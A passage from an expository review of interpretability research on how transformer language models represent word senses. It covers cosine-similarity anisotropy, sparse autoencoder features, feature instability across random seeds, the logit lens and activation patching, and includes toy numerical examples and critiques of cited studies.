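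The gap of nearly 20 points between the two collections is harder to explain. Words in both have just under three senses on average, and limiting each sense to five examples left the gap almost unchanged. Teglia and colleagues concluded that dictionary examples of the same sense resemble each other more and differ more clearly from examples of other senses. If so, part of the 90% reflects clear-cut example sentences. However, in DeBERTa-v3's first layer, different senses had an average similarity of 0.80 in SemCor but only 0.26 in the Oxford examples, which is odd because vectors in that layer should still mostly reflect the word form. Something besides sense may differ between the two collections, or between the calculations.

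Large left-to-right models can also do the task by generating text. Meconi, Stirpe and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Understand Word Senses?*, found that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 chose senses about as well as specialized systems and could explain words in context with up to 98% accuracy. This shows that information about word senses is somewhere in such models, but not what form it takes in the residual stream.

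### Why similarities barely differ

Bihani and Rayz (2021), in *Low Anisotropy Sense Retrofitting (LASeR)*, concluded that the original vectors do not significantly distinguish the senses of a word. For words with several senses, they calculated the average cosine similarity between uses with the same sense and between uses with different senses. In BERT, the same-sense average was higher by at most 0.12. In GPT-2, the difference was never more than 0.07, and it was 0.01 in the last layer.

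One reason for such small differences is that the vectors lie in a narrow cone. If vectors pointed evenly in all directions, two random words would have an average cosine similarity of 0. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) found that the average in GPT-2 was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. In BERT, it was above 0 in every layer. If random words average 0.99, two uses of a word with a similarity of 0.95 are unusually far apart.

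The toy vectors for "bank" show how a classifier can still work inside a narrow cone. Suppose every vector in the model has a third number, which is always 20. The centroids become (4, 2, 20) and (4, −2, 20), and the new use becomes (6, 1, 20). These are its cosine similarities:

| Compared with | Without the third number | With the third number |
|---|---|---|
| Financial centroid | 0.96 | 0.994 |
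| River centroid | 0.81 | 0.985 |
| An unrelated word, (−4, 1) | −0.92 | 0.88 |

The difference between the two senses' scores has shrunk from 0.15 to 0.009, but the financial centroid is still closer. A nearest-centroid classifier uses only the order of the two scores, and the third number raises both.

Bihani and Rayz tried to correct for the cone by subtracting the average similarity of random words from both of their scores, but this can't change the difference between the scores. In the toy case, subtracting 0.88 from 0.994 and 0.985 still leaves a difference of 0.009, whereas removing the third number from the vectors restores the difference of 0.15. They later removed the strongest common direction from the vectors themselves, then moved uses with the same sense label closer together. The difference in BERT's layer 9 rose from 0.09 to 0.39, but the new figure is weak evidence about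 what BERT encodes, because the second step used the correct labels.

A word's sense is also easier to detect by comparing a use with the average of many uses than by comparing it with another single use. Suppose a word's sense contributes a part of length 1 to its vector, in opposite directions for two senses, and the rest of the sentence contributes a part of length 3 in a random direction. The whole vector then has a length of about √10, and two uses have an average cosine similarity of 0.1 if they share a sense and −0.1 if they don't. In the centroid of many uses of one sense, the random parts mostly cancel and leave the sense part. A new use has a similarity of about 0.32 with the right centroid and −0.32 with the wrong one, so the gap is more than three times as large.

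Measurements from real models fit this account. These are the figures for DeBERTa-v3 on SemCor from Teglia and colleagues:

| Layer | Same-sense similarity | Different-sense similarity | Difference | Nearest-centroid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 49.0 |
| 8 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.12 | 71.1 |
| 12 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.03 | 55.2 |

In layer 8, one of DeBERTa-v3's two best layers on SemCor, the difference is only 0.12, the same as the largest that Bihani and Rayz found in BERT. The difference also isn't a reliable measure of sense information. In BERT it fell from 0.12 at layer 6 to 0.07 at layer 11, and Bihani and Rayz interpreted this drop as a loss of sense information. But the nearest-centroid scores of Teglia and colleagues rose between the same two layers, by 1.6 points for one version of BERT-base and 3.2 for the other.

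### A few numbers dominate cosine similarity

The third number in the toy example has close counterparts in real models. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, split the cosine similarity between random words into the contribution from each of the 768 numbers. In the later layers of four transformers, between one and five numbers dominated the total. The most extreme case was XLNet, a relative of BERT, where one number in the final layer averaged 180 while the others averaged close to 0.

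A large number that is the same in every vector only compresses the similarity scores, but one that varies can change which vectors look similar. Timkey and van Schijndel removed one number from every vector in layer 11 of BERT and recalculated the similarities. The new scores explained less than 5% of the variance in the old ones. The dominant numbers were strongly correlated with a token's position in the text and with punctuation, neither of which has much to do with meaning.

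This kind of variation can cause classification errors. In the toy case, suppose the third number happens to average 8 in the financial examples and 20 in the river examples. The new use, (6, 1, 20), then has a similarity of 0.971 with the financial centroid and 0.985 with the river centroid, so the method wrongly assigns it the river sense. A linear probe could avoid the error by giving the third number a weight of 0. Cosine similarity has no adjustable weights, so a poor nearest-centroid score doesn't prove that the sense is missing from the vector.

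A simple remedy is to standardize the vectors by subtracting each number's average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that every number varies by a similar amount. Cosine similarities agreed better with human judgments of word similarity after standardization. Timkey and van Schijndel also set individual numbers to zero and measured how much the models' predictions changed. The numbers that dominated cosine similarity were generally not the ones that most affected the predictions, so raw cosine similarity can be a poor guide to which numbers a model relies on.

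### What the clusters support

The clusters support the difference claim better than the other two claims about senses. Uses of a word with different senses have reliably different vectors, and centroids computed from one set of sentences can identify senses in others. It's less certain that the sense itself causes the difference, because different senses also tend to appear among different words. Loureiro and colleagues compared BERT with FastText, a simple classifier that averages context-free embeddings of the words in a sentence. FastText scored 93.8% on CoarseWSD-20, only two points below BERT-large, so knowing the topic is enough to identify the sense in many sentences about cranes or Java. But when every sense counted equally, FastText scored 84.9 and BERT scored 96.4, so BERT does offer more than a list of nearby words, especially for rare senses.

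Coenen and colleagues tested the influence of context by joining two sentences that used the same word in different senses, such as "went" to London and "went" prone. In BERT's final layer, the word's vector was closer to the wrong sense's centroid in 2.4% of the separate sentences and 8.2% of the joined ones. Adding a random sentence did not have this effect on the similarities. The vector apparently took on some of the meaning of the word's other occurrence, even though the grammar of the joined sentence kept the two uses apart. The low error rates are not comparable with the benchmark scores, because there were only two senses to choose from and the centroids seem to have included the test sentences.

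Support for the direction claim is weaker. The line between two centroids of "bank" gives a direction that separates those two senses in new sentences. But the classifier chooses only among the senses of "bank", so we can't tell from its accuracy whether the same direction would respond to "loan" or "cashier". The learned projection works across many words, but it identifies a subspace of at least dozens of dimensions rather than a direction for any particular sense.

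The clusters don't support the claim that BERT stores word senses. Researchers calculate the centroids from labelled sentences, and the method doesn't require the model to contain them. The clusters also don't always match dictionary senses. When Loureiro and colleagues mapped uses of "spring", uses like "spring 2005" formed a separate cluster from other uses for the season.

Ethayarajh argued more directly against a fixed set of sense vectors. Words such as "the", "of" and "to" have few senses, yet their vectors varied more between contexts than those of almost any other words. This is strong evidence against the idea that a model simply replaces a word's vector with one of a few stored sense vectors. But the model could still add a stored sense vector to a residual stream that also carries much other information about the context.

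## Splitting vectors into sense directions with dictionary learning

Dictionary learning searches for directions without labels, unlike the BERT centroids, which came from labelled sentences. Given a large collection of vectors, it finds a list of directions, called a dictionary, such that each vector is close to a sum of just a few of them. If a model represents word senses as directions, some of those directions should appear in the dictionary.

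### One vector as a sum of senses

The idea goes back to context-free word embeddings. "Tie" can be an item of clothing, a drawn match or a physical act, and all three senses share a vector. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, proposed a thought experiment in which someone labels every "tie" in the training text as tie₁, tie₂ or tie₃ and trains a separate vector for each. They argued that the ordinary vector is close to a weighted sum of these sense vectors:

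v(tie) ≈ α₁v(tie₁) + α₂v(tie₂) + α₃v(tie₃)

Each weight is a sense's share of the word's occurrences. If a word has two senses that occur *f*₁ and *f*₂ times, the first weight is *f*₁/(*f*₁ + *f*₂). Suppose the financial and river senses of "bank" would have the vectors (4, 3) and (4, −3), and 90% of uses are financial. The shared vector is then 0.9 × (4, 3) + 0.1 × (4, −3) = (4, 2.4). Its cosine similarity is 0.995 with the financial vector and 0.38 with the river vector.

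The weights depend on how often each sense occurs because a word's vector reflects the average of its contexts. Arora and colleagues assumed a simple model of text in which the topic at each point is a vector, and words are more likely to occur when their vectors point in a similar direction. Under this model, one can recover the vector for "bank" by averaging the vectors of the words around each occurrence, averaging the results over all occurrences and applying a fixed linear transformation. If 90% of the occurrences are financial, they get 90% of the weight in that average, and the linear transformation preserves this weighting.

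The researchers tested the recovery step on words they had held out. The transformed averages had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 with the real vectors, compared with 0.58 before the transformation. To test the weighted sum, they made artificial ambiguous words by replacing both words of a random pair with one made-up word throughout Wikipedia. They already had vectors for the two original words, which served as the "senses". With ten such pairs, the similarity between predicted and trained vectors was about 0.9. It was still above 0.7 with 30,000 pairs, which covered about 90% of the vocabulary.

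A test on real words used approximate sense vectors built from WordNet's definitions and example sentences. The vector of an ambiguous word had an average cosine similarity of 0.72 to 0.76 with the closest weighted sum of its sense vectors. A random vector in 300 dimensions would have a similarity of about 0.1 with the closest weighted sum of three sense vectors. A weighted sum of sense vectors is therefore a good approximation of an ambiguous word's vector, but a similarity of 0.74 accounts for only about 55% of the vector's squared length.

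### Recovering the senses with sparse coding

The formula doesn't reveal what the senses are, since there are infinitely many ways to write (4, 2.4) as a sum of two vectors. Arora and colleagues narrowed the choice by making different words share directions. They used sparse coding, which looks for a dictionary A₁, A₂, … and weights that minimize the total squared error of

v(w) ≈ α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + … + α₂₀₀₀A₂₀₀₀

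over all words *w*, with at most five nonzero weights per word. There are far more words than directions, so a direction for "tie" as clothing also has to serve "trousers" and "blouse". The researchers called these directions atoms of discourse. These are the five atoms for each of two words, described by the words nearest to them:

| "tie" | "spring" |
|---|---|
| trousers, blouse, waistcoat | beginning, until, months |
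| season, teams, winning | dampers, brakes, suspension |
| scoreline, goalless, equaliser | flower, flowers, flowering |
| wires, cables, wiring | creek, brook, river |
| operatic, soprano, mezzo | humid, winters, summers |

Using only the word vectors, the method separated clothing from sport for "tie" and car parts from streams for "spring". Arora and colleagues note that it often makes a mistake in the last atom or two, and "operatic" is presumably one. The atoms also don't match senses one to one. Two atoms for "tie" concern sport, and up to three for "spring" could relate to the season. The atoms are topics, and the researchers call them too coarse to stand in for senses because WordNet distinguishes far more than 2,000 senses.

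A test called the police lineup compared the method with people. It used 200 ambiguous words with 704 senses, each described by eight related words. One sense of "bat", for instance, was "navigate nocturnal mouse wing cave sonic fly dark". Given a word and 20 senses, most of them from other words, the method or person had to pick the word's true senses. When the method picked four senses per word, 65% of its picks were correct and it found 75% of the true senses. Graduate students who had used English as a second language for 7 to 10 years performed similarly. However, the scoring combined the atoms with the word's own vector, so the result is better evidence about what the vector contains than about the atoms.

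These results are for word vectors that predate transformers. A token's row in a transformer's embedding matrix may well be a similar mixture of senses, but Arora and colleagues did not test this.

### "Left" in BERT

Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, applied sparse coding to the activation vectors of a 12-layer BERT. They learned a single dictionary for the vectors from all layers, because whatever one layer adds to the residual stream should still be visible in later layers. They first held the dictionary fixed and found non-negative weights for each vector that kept both the squared error and the sum of the weights small. They then adjusted the dictionary with those weights fixed, and repeated the two steps. They also reduced the influence of very common words such as "the".

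They interpreted each direction, which they called a transformer factor, by looking at the words on which it was most active. At layer 0, the top examples of factor 30 were uses of "left" in several senses, including "left his family", "left hand" and "left halfback". At layer 2, most involved leaving, though "what was left of this tropical depression" was also among them. At layer 4, all the top examples were the verb. The direction was the same at every layer, so the change came from the activation vectors.

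Yun and colleagues then measured the separation on the Brown corpus, in which people have marked the part of speech of every word. At layer 0, factor 30 was about as active on average for the verb "left" as for other uses of the word. It was more active for the verb at layer 2, and even more so at layer 4. A classifier that used only the factor's activity at layer 4 identified the verb with an F1 score of 96.5%, compared with 96.3% for a version of BERT fine-tuned to label parts of speech and 94.1% for an older tagger. The classifier had an easier job because it only had to learn a threshold for one word, while the taggers were presumably built for all words.

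This is good evidence that a single direction can separate uses of a word in new text. But the test only checked whether "left" was a verb, which is a coarser distinction than word sense. The top examples at layer 4 include "left everything to his son" and "had left thousands unemployed", where "left" doesn't mean "departed". Factor 30 may therefore represent "left" as a verb in general, rather than the sense "leaving, exiting" that Yun and colleagues assigned to it.

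Some of their other examples match a single word sense less closely. They describe factor 33 as "light" in the sense of what makes things visible, but its top examples include a light-brown Volkswagen and a "sympathetic light". They describe factor 16 as "Park" as a personal name, but it is also highly active on "theme park guests" and "Central Park Zoo". Factor 47 is active on both "tree" and "plant", so it seems to represent vegetation rather than a use of one word. The dictionary evidently contains directions for particular words and for subjects that many words share.

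### How a sparse autoencoder works

Sparse coding has to search for the best weights for every new vector. A sparse autoencoder replaces the search with one quick calculation. It turns an activation vector *x* into a much longer list of feature activations *f* and then uses the list to rebuild the vector:

*f* = ReLU(W_enc(*x* − b_dec) + b_enc)

*x̂* = W_dec *f* + b_dec

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The encoder matrix W_enc has one row per feature, so each activation is a dot product with the input, shifted by a learned amount b_enc. The columns of the decoder matrix W_dec are the feature directions, and b_dec is a constant vector. Training minimizes the loss

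‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … )

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second penalizes activity. A larger λ leaves fewer features active but usually makes the reconstruction worse. Researchers keep the columns of W_dec at a fixed length, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making the activations smaller and the directions longer.

The penalty can produce a sense direction that the transformer doesn't use. In the toy residual stream, the loan vector (4, 3) and the river vector (4, −3) for "bank" were each the sum of a part for the word form and a part for the subject. An autoencoder could learn (1, 0) for the word, (0, 1) for money and (0, −1) for rivers. The loan vector then needs activations of 4 and 3, which add up to 7. The autoencoder could also learn (0.8, 0.6) for "bank" in financial text and (0.8, −0.6) for "bank" in river text. Each vector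 then needs a single activation of 5. Both dictionaries rebuild the vectors perfectly, but the second has the lower loss.

If a dictionary has separate directions for words and subjects, the money direction that helps to rebuild "bank" can also help to rebuild "loan" and "cashier". Covering every combination of 1,000 words and 100 subjects would take 1,100 of these reusable directions, or up to 100,000 if each direction stood for one combination. Whether an autoencoder learns a feature for one sense of "bank" may therefore depend on how many features it has.

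### Do different senses activate different features?

Minegishi and colleagues tested autoencoders on 1,112 pairs of sentences from Word-in-Context, a dataset in which the sentences in each pair share a target word. The word has the same sense in half of the pairs and different senses in the rest, such as "space" in "the astronauts walked in outer space" and "the space between his teeth". They chose words that are a single token in GPT-2 and compared the most active feature at the target word in each sentence. A pair counts as correct if the two features are the same when the word's sense is the same, and different when it changes. Guessing gives 50% accuracy.

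On layer 4 of GPT-2 small, accuracy rose from 60% with 6,144 features to 67% with 49,152, then fell to 66% with 98,304. The researchers also tested existing autoencoders. Joseph Bloom's set for GPT-2, apparently the one with the "may" features, reached 66%. Its most active feature was the same in 94% of the same-sense pairs, but also in 62% of the different-sense pairs. Autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M scored 52% and 51%, barely better than guessing. By this test, the most active feature usually depends on the word rather than its sense.

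The researchers also wanted to know whether newer types of autoencoder separate senses better. TopK autoencoders keep only the *k* largest activations, and JumpReLU autoencoders set activations below a learned threshold to zero. Their designers wanted a better trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity. Minegishi and colleagues ranked the types by F1 score, which here combines the share of same-sense pairs with the same top feature and the share of same-feature pairs with the same sense. The middle column of this table is calculated from their published scores for layer 4:

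| Type | Same sense, same top feature | Different senses, different top features | F1 | Active features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 90% | 53% | 0.762 | 531 |
| TopK (*k* = 384) | 62% | 73% | 0.655 | 383 |
| JumpReLU (threshold 0.001) | over 99% | under 1% | 0.667 | 729 |

ReLU had the highest F1, and Minegishi and colleagues concluded that a better trade-off does not necessarily give features with clearer meanings. The conclusion is plausible, but the F1 ranking is poor evidence for it. An autoencoder whose top feature never depended on the sense would score 0.667, the same as JumpReLU in the table, and TopK has the lowest F1 of the three even though it separated different senses most often. The layer 6 results are clearer, because by the same calculation ReLU does better than this version of TopK at both grouping same-sense pairs and separating different-sense pairs.

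The number of active features is a bigger concern. A reconstruction that uses 531 directions at once is hardly sparse in a residual stream with 768 dimensions. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight autoencoders on the same model, with averages of only 35 to 44 active features. The JumpReLU version in the table was also less sparse than the ReLU one, so the experiment didn't compare them at equal sparsity.

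Comparing only the most active feature can also miss a difference in sense. If an autoencoder learned the reusable directions for "bank", the word direction would be the most active feature in both sentences, with an activation of 4, and the subject direction would come second, with 3. The pair would count as a failure even though another feature separated the senses perfectly. The opposite error can occur when the top feature differs for reasons unrelated to sense. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that the top feature may not represent the word's meaning and suggest comparing all the active features.

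Their results on depth and attention are hard to interpret for the same reason. Different senses of a word had different top features more often from about layer 6 onward. Within layer 4, this happened more often with autoencoders trained on the attention output than with those trained on the MLP output or the residual stream. The researchers concluded that attention helps to distinguish senses, which is plausible because only attention can bring in context. But an autoencoder with random activations would almost never have the same top feature twice, so it would separate senses almost perfectly on this measure. The autoencoder for the attention output had a lower F1 score than the other two, and reconstruction error grew in the deeper layers, so some of the apparent separation could be noise.

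### Splitting and merging with dictionary size

A sense feature may exist only in dictionaries of a certain size. Leask and colleagues compared eight autoencoders for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 features, by inserting features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some features improved the reconstruction because they added information that the smaller dictionary had missed. For example, the dictionary with 1,536 features had one for "make sure" that had no counterpart in the dictionary with 768. Other features made the reconstruction worse because they duplicated information already there, and the researchers could swap these for similar features in the smaller dictionary.

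Leask and colleagues expected features to split into more specific ones, as other researchers had already reported. But some features in the larger dictionaries resembled several features in the smaller one. They explain this with colored shapes. A dictionary can represent three colors and three shapes with six features, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger dictionary can have nine features, one for each combination, so that only one is active at a time. The sparsity penalty favors the nine features, although they add no information. The two dictionaries for "bank" differ in the same way.

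The researchers then trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features. It rebuilt them from 2,304 more basic directions, using about four for each feature, and explained 55% of their variance. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, German and words starting with a capital E, among others. A feature for rugby included one for words starting with R. Features that look like pure concepts can therefore contain some of the word's spelling, much as the 4 in (4, 3) represents the word "bank".

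The reverse problem is a single feature that covers several senses. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, found one in GPT-2 large that was active both for "too" meaning "excessively" and for "too" meaning "also". Another covered "let" in "let's go", in "let me now turn to" and in the sense of giving permission. In Gemma 2 9B, one feature covered both edible cookies and web cookies. Levinson tried to prevent this by training a small second autoencoder alongside the main one and penalizing any of the main one's feature directions that the second could easily rebuild from shared parts. The new dictionary had two features for "too" and three for "let".

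The new features are not clearly better. Levinson scored each feature by how well a language model could use a written description of it to tell real examples from altered ones, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The shared feature for "too" scored 0.73, while the two that replaced it scored 0.68 and 0.17. The average over all features rose slightly, from 0.230 to 0.248, but squared reconstruction error increased by 9.3%.

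The two new "too" features must also overlap on some uses of the word. Their correlations with the old feature were 0.71 and 0.80, and the squares of these add up to 1.14. For rare features that are never active on the same token, that sum can't be noticeably above 1.

### Splitting and merging with random seeds

Two autoencoders of the same size can learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They matched the features of two autoencoders as closely as possible and counted a pair as shared if both the encoder and the decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The autoencoders shared 42% of features for Pythia 160M, and 30% for a larger dictionary on Llama 3 8B. With nine seeds,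 about 35% of features appeared in only one autoencoder. Some of these still had good descriptions, so a single run can miss features that people can interpret.

Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is one useful way to divide up the space, rather than a list of the features a model uses. Arora and colleagues had found substantial overlap when they repeated sparse coding from different starting points, but they were fitting only 2,000 directions to one vector per word. Paulo and Belrose's main figures are for MLP outputs, so results for the residual stream could differ.

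In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. On average, a feature from one autoencoder had a close match in about 75% of the others. About 52% of features were stable, with a match in at least 95% of the autoencoders, and 10% were unstable, with a match in at most 5%. More training reduced the unstable share at first, but it leveled off at around 8%.

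Removing stable features from the reconstruction did much more damage to its accuracy and to the model's predictions than removing unstable ones, even though the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to compensate for their lower activity. The unstable features also tended to track spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their machine-written descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features. ReLU autoencoders had almost no unstable features (0.3% to 0.6%), but their reconstructions were less accurate.

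Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features of different runs occupied much the same part of the space, even though the individual directions differed. They reproduced this with artificial data by creating 100 features in 32 dimensions and placing 20 of them in a single plane. Autoencoders with different seeds found the other 80 almost every time, but a direction in the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing. When many related directions lie in one plane, different sets of directions can describe it about equally well.

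This could matter for word senses. The months form a circle in a plane, so two autoencoders might divide it differently and only one might have a direction close to "May". Coenen and colleagues also found signs that BERT concentrates sense information in a subspace. A missing sense feature would then be weak evidence that the model doesn't represent the sense. The autoencoder researchers caution that their experiments don't prove every unstable feature arises this way, and they didn't test word senses separately.

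Rare senses are probably the easiest to miss. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial vectors from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with some features much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true features. The other three types recovered only 7% to 9%, and almost all of them were the most common features. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that a dictionary contains a direction for an unusual sense of an uncommon word.

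Korznikov and colleagues also showed that a plausible description of a feature proves little. They trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B while keeping some parts random. In one version, each feature direction had to stay within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of its random starting point. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for how well people or machines could interpret their features, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. Their scores were also close for how well individual features matched known concepts (0.69 against 0.72) and for targeted edits to the model's behavior (0.73 against 0.72). Gerasimov and colleagues found that features from a GPT-2 with random weights could also score well on interpretability, but few reappeared when the training was repeated with a new seed. Repeating the training is therefore a useful check on a sense feature.

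### Sense features and the direction claim

A fixed direction can mark a sense without being the only direction that does. A feature that separates two senses in new sentences is evidence of such a direction even if another autoencoder lacks that feature, because anyone can measure how far the model's vectors extend along it. Disagreement between dictionaries is a much bigger problem for counting features to find out how many senses a model distinguishes, or for treating each feature as a vector that the model stores.

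Factor 30 is the best of these examples. Yun and colleagues learned the direction without sense labels, and it separated the verb "left" from other uses in a corpus with independent labels. A threshold on one existing direction is much less likely to fit the labels by chance than a probe with 768 adjustable weights. But the researchers chose the example from a large dictionary, so we can't tell how typical it is. Minegishi and colleagues' results suggest that such clear separation is uncommon, at least in a word's most active feature.

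A feature that is active for both "loan" and the financial sense of "bank" represents a subject, like the atoms of Arora and colleagues or the vegetation factor in BERT. It can still identify the sense when combined with the word form. The vector then encodes the sense as two reusable parts, which an autoencoder may or may not merge into one feature.

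## How an ambiguous word's vector changes from layer to layer

BERT learns to identify the word at each position, so a vector that represents the word's meaning stays useful up to the last layer. A left-to-right model has to turn the vector at "bank" into a prediction of the next word. The sense of "bank" matters for that prediction, but the top layers may represent that sense differently from the lower ones. Several studies have therefore followed ambiguous words through every layer of left-to-right models.

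### The logit lens and KL divergence

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in *interpreting GPT* (2020). The lens applies the model's unembedding to a vector from an earlier layer, which gives a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax then converts the logits to probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing by the sum of the results. These probabilities are the prediction the model would make if it skipped the remaining layers.

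In a 48-layer version of GPT-2, the logit lens often showed a sensible guess for the next token by the middle layers. After "model with 175", for example, the guess was "million" and then changed to a comma, while the real text continued with "billion". The guesses almost never resembled the current token, even in the early layers. nostalgebraist suggested that GPT-2 has to trade off keeping the current token against producing the next one, because it has a fixed number of layers for both.

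The lens can show only information that resembles a prediction, and it works better on some models than on others. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), which introduced a refined version of the lens, reports one example in which the original gave no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21.

Researchers often compare two predictions using KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. If *P*(*i*) and *Q*(*i*) are the probabilities of token *i* in two contexts, then

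KL(*P*‖*Q*) = the sum over all tokens of *P*(*i*) ln(*P*(*i*)/*Q*(*i*)).

Suppose only "opened" and "eroded" can follow "bank". One context gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other 0.1 and 0.9. The divergence is 0.9 ln 9 + 0.1 ln(1/9) = 1.76. Identical predictions have a divergence of zero. There is no upper limit, because the divergence grows when one context makes a token likely and the other gives it a probability near zero.

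### One word in two contexts

Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) combined these tools with cosine distance in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*. They studied three left-to-right models: GPT-2 Small (12 layers), Llama-3.2-3B (28 layers) and Qwen2.5-32B (64 layers). The words they tested included homonyms, such as "bank" and "crane", and polysemes with a newer sense from technology or slang, such as "mouse" and "cloud". Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted the sentences, and the researchers edited them.

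Two of the homonyms, "can" and "will", are both modal verbs, like "may", and nouns. The sentences for "can" were "The soup can is empty" and "I can help you tomorrow", and those for "will" included "I will see you tomorrow morning" and "She has a strong will to succeed". Both uses of each word are spelled in lowercase, unlike "may" and "May", so any difference between their vectors must come from the context. The researchers report only averages over all words, not separate results for these two.

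At each layer, Scott and colleagues took the word's vector in both contexts and measured the cosine distance between the two. They also applied the logit lens to each vector and calculated the KL divergence between the resulting predictions. Depending on the model, they used 156 to 167 pairs of sentences for homonyms and 86 to 94 for polysemes. They grouped the layers into early, middle and late after looking at their first results. These are the average cosine distances for homonyms, along with a control described below:

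| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (mean) | 0.069 | 0.215 | 0.167 |
| Llama-3.2-3B (median) | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (median) | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, reordered sentences (median) | 0.113 | 0.223 | 0.190 |

In all three models, the two vectors moved apart and then partly back together, but the predictions kept diverging. In GPT-2, the average KL divergence rose from 2.08 in the early layers to 10.70 in the middle and 16.45 in the late layers. Some late values in the larger models were infinite, so the researchers ranked the values and scaled the ranks from 0 to 1. The median rank rose from 0.14 to 0.82 in Llama and from 0.14 to 0.89 in Qwen. Polysemes followed the same pattern as homonyms.

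Scott and colleagues concluded that the late layers preserve the distinction between senses in a form that cosine distance captures less and less. A toy example shows how this could happen. Suppose a vector has three numbers, one each for the word form, the sense and the upcoming prediction, and the unembedding uses only the third. In a middle layer, the two uses of "bank" have the vectors (4, 3, 0) and (4, −3, 0). Their cosine distance is 0.72, but the logit lens gives the same prediction for both. In a late layer, the vectors are (4, 0, 2) and (4, 0, −2). Their cosine distance has fallen to 0.40, but if the third number is the score of "opened" and its negative is the score of "eroded", the KL divergence between the two predictions has risen from 0 to 3.9.

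### What the rise and fall could mean

The word-order control tests whether the distances reflect only a word's position or role in the sentence. For Llama, Scott and colleagues compared the vectors of the same word in pairs like "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". These distances were much smaller than those for homonyms at every layer, so position and role alone can't explain the homonym distances.

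But the two sentences in a control pair contain almost the same words, while "The soup can is empty" and "I can help you tomorrow" share only "can". The larger distances for homonyms could therefore come from differences in the surrounding words rather than in sense. A better control would use the same sense in two unrelated sentences, such as "The soup can is empty" and "He kicked a rusty can".

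The control shows the same rise and fall, even though "cat" and "mouse" keep the same meanings. Between the middle and late layers, the median distance fell by 15% for the control's reordered sentences and by 12% for the homonyms. The late fall in Llama is therefore probably a general property of its vectors rather than a step in handling ambiguity.

In GPT-2, cosine distance reflects the distinction when measured after the unembedding. For polysemes, the average distance between the two sets of logits rose from 0.10 to 0.29 to 0.41. The unembedding is a linear map, so it only mixes and reweights the numbers in the vector. The fall in the raw distance may therefore come from the few large numbers that Timkey and van Schijndel found to dominate cosine similarity in GPT-2 and other models. In the late layers of the other two models, however, the distance between the logits fell, from 0.65 to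 0.55 in Llama and from 0.71 to 0.61 in Qwen.

The average KL divergence of 16.45 also seems far too high for ordinary next-word predictions, since it means that tokens likely in one context are typically about 14 million times less likely in the other. One possible reason is that the calculation left out the normalization that GPT-2 applies before the unembedding. nostalgebraist normalized each vector first, but Scott and colleagues mention only multiplying by the unembedding matrix. Without normalization, longer vectors give more extreme predictions. In a two-token case, doubling the logits from (1, −1) and (−1, 1) to (2, −2) and (−2, 2) raises the KL divergence from 1.5 to 3.9 but leaves their cosine distance unchanged. If so, some of the increase in KL divergence over the layers could reflect growing vectors rather than a sharper distinction.

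The lens's predictions for the two contexts were likely to diverge somewhat across layers in any case. Before the first layer, the word has the same token embedding in both contexts, so the lens gives nearly the same prediction for both. The experiment also included only pairs for which the model's next-token predictions had a KL divergence above 0.5.

It's unclear where in the sentence they applied this filter. One pair that passed for all three models was "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs". The text up to "pen" is identical, so the cosine distance and KL divergence at that word would both be zero in every layer. The pair could pass only if the filter used a later position, but the paper describes measuring distance at the word itself.

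Other pairs have a milder version of this problem. In "The bank of the river was muddy", nothing before "bank" suggests a river. *ICA Lens* (2026), which uses independent component analysis to break vectors into components, gives the example of a text that mentions a bank with counters and vaults, then a bank of earth beside a river. At the second "bank", the active components included "Financial" and "Investment", because the words about earth and the river came later. The distance between two such vectors depends on the text before each word, which may not include the clue to its sense.

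### Swapping vectors between contexts

The distance between two vectors doesn't show whether a model uses the difference, so Scott and colleagues used activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the technique with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". A researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt but replaces one activation with the corresponding one from the Louvre run. If the prediction moves from "Rome" toward "Paris", that activation carries information that distinguishes the two prompts.

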